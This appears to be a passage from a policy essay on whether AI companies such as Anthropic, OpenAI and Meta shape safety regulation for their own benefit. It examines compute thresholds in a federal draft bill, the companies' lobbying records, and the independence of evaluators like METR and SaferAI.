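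A self-interested leading company would do less alone than it asks of everyone, but so would a sincere one with reckless rivals, because a long wait might only let them take the lead. So the 14 days barely help to tell the two apart. The size of the effect is a bigger problem for Amodei. Using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day rule would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day rule by 37 days, because research would carry on with the previous model. Both delays are shorter than the year or two whose benefits Amodei had written about in September.

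In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but wants AI research paused as soon as possible. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. His position lets Anthropic keep selling its products, though many people with no shares in the company also oppose a pause.

### Whether small firms would escape

Sacks's most concrete objection to the October draft is to its threshold for frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the draft includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Sacks said this would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

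A rough calculation supports him. Assume that one AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour:

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 6.9 million chip-hours

That comes to about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can already afford. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same training run will cost about $1.7 million in six years. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A similar revenue test would largely answer Sacks's objection.

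The low threshold is evidence of a built-in advantage but poor evidence of a plan, because the European Union's AI Act already used 10²⁵. The rest of the draft would also be an odd way to keep out competitors. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Hashim, predicts that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Cheap, undemanding audits would help start-ups as well as Anthropic, so the draft looks better designed to protect Anthropic from the government than from its rivals.

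### OpenAI and Meta by the same rule

| Company | What its leaders say about catastrophe | What it has done about rules |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Serious risk | Asked California to narrow SB 1047, a 2024 safety bill, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Supported SB 53 in 2025. Wrote a federal draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act |
| OpenAI | Has varied | Opposed SB 1047. Asked EU officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose AI as inherently high-risk. Supported a California bill on companion chatbots |
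| Meta | Mostly dismissive | Opposed SB 1047. Funds super PACs that fight state AI bills |

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would have put binding safety duties on its most powerful models. That opposition is hard to reconcile with a plan to win regulation by spreading fear. Defenders of the capture theory can reply that OpenAI wanted a federal law it could shape. This is plausible, and it can be tested by whether OpenAI backs a federal bill with comparable duties. Without such a test, any position a company takes on a bill can be treated as evidence of a selfish motive.

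The charge of self-serving drafting fits OpenAI about as well as it fits Anthropic, since OpenAI's EU paper asked for lighter treatment of its own kind of product. Meta is more plainly self-interested. It plays down the danger and opposes the rules, so nobody accuses it of promoting fear, but its leaders' reassurances deserve the same suspicion as Anthropic's warnings.

The full text of a bill may also not show who weakened it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators cut safety and liability provisions from SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. A company that publicly supports the final law may have argued privately for the cuts, so an investigator needs its letters on earlier drafts as well as its endorsement.

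### METR and Anthropic's shares

Evaluators' independence matters a great deal if they are to work inside AI companies. Strom (2026) claims in *The 'AI Regulator' The Companies Are Agitating For Is...the AI Companies* that the companies want an outside nonprofit to become the industry's de facto regulator. Foundation for Freedom Online calls METR "Anthropic's favored" evaluator and complains that investors in AI companies also fund the organisations that assess them.

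The charge is that METR depends on Anthropic's success because METR's donors own Anthropic shares. For that to be true, these donors must supply much of METR's money, their donations must rise and fall with the value of their shares, and METR must need the money enough to soften its findings.

Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn have both invested in Anthropic and funded AI safety work. Their link to METR is weaker. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article critical of these funding ties, reports that METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million in 2022 from Moskovitz's grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, and that METR has since deliberately diversified its funding, with donors including the Pew Charitable Trusts. METR has said that it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits.

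The newsletter's figures need checking against METR's tax returns and Coefficient Giving's grant database. It gives $336 million as Coefficient Giving's spending both on AI safety research and on all causes, while The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* puts the total for all causes at about $7 billion. Most of that came from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, so past grants didn't depend on Anthropic's share price. But The Next Web expects the next wave of safety funding to come from shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. If it does, a fall in those shares would also shrink the budget for examining the companies.

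The charge fits some other evaluators better. SaferAI rates companies' safety practices, and its main funder, Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. An Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on its methods. SaferAI ranks Anthropic first but has lowered the company's score three times.

METR has been critical too. In November 2026 it published a review concluding that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. An evaluator protecting its donors' shares would probably have kept quiet. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that a compromised evaluator would publish such a criticism 20 percent of the time and an independent one 60 percent. Someone who initially thought METR was equally likely to be either should now put the chance that it is compromised at 25 percent.

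That reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. Outsiders see the criticisms METR published, but not any that it dropped or toned down. Investors might welcome the news that Anthropic's research is speeding up, but they would be unlikely to welcome a finding that its risk report was inaccurate. METR also works with unreleased models only because companies let it. In a separate assessment that month, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. This dependence on access threatens METR's independence more directly than anybody's shares do. A legal right of access would reduce the dependence, and Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators could provide one if the companies couldn't choose or dismiss the evaluators.

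### What survives, and the problem of motive

The theory that AI companies invented the fear has little support. Altman and Amodei were worried before they had these companies to protect, and people with nothing to gain share the worry. There is good evidence that companies draft rules to suit themselves, most clearly in Anthropic's October draft. Any law with fixed costs and a low threshold would probably give larger companies a built-in advantage, but its size depends on details that Congress hasn't settled. After a law passes, researchers could measure compliance costs as a share of revenue and count how many new developers enter the market.

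Public records are much better at showing what a company asked for than why. The clause about harm to the developer could come from greed, from fear of a hostile administration (roughly how Hashim reads the draft), or from an honest belief that AI is safer if Anthropic stays in business. That last motive is especially hard for an investigator to deal with, because someone who holds this belief sincerely sees the company's interest and the public's as the same. Most people also have mixed motives and are not always good judges of their own.

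The most useful evidence of motive would be a private message that contradicts a public warning, or a drafting history of the October bill that shows who added each clause and what reason they gave colleagues at the time. Lobbying law doesn't require Anthropic to publish either.
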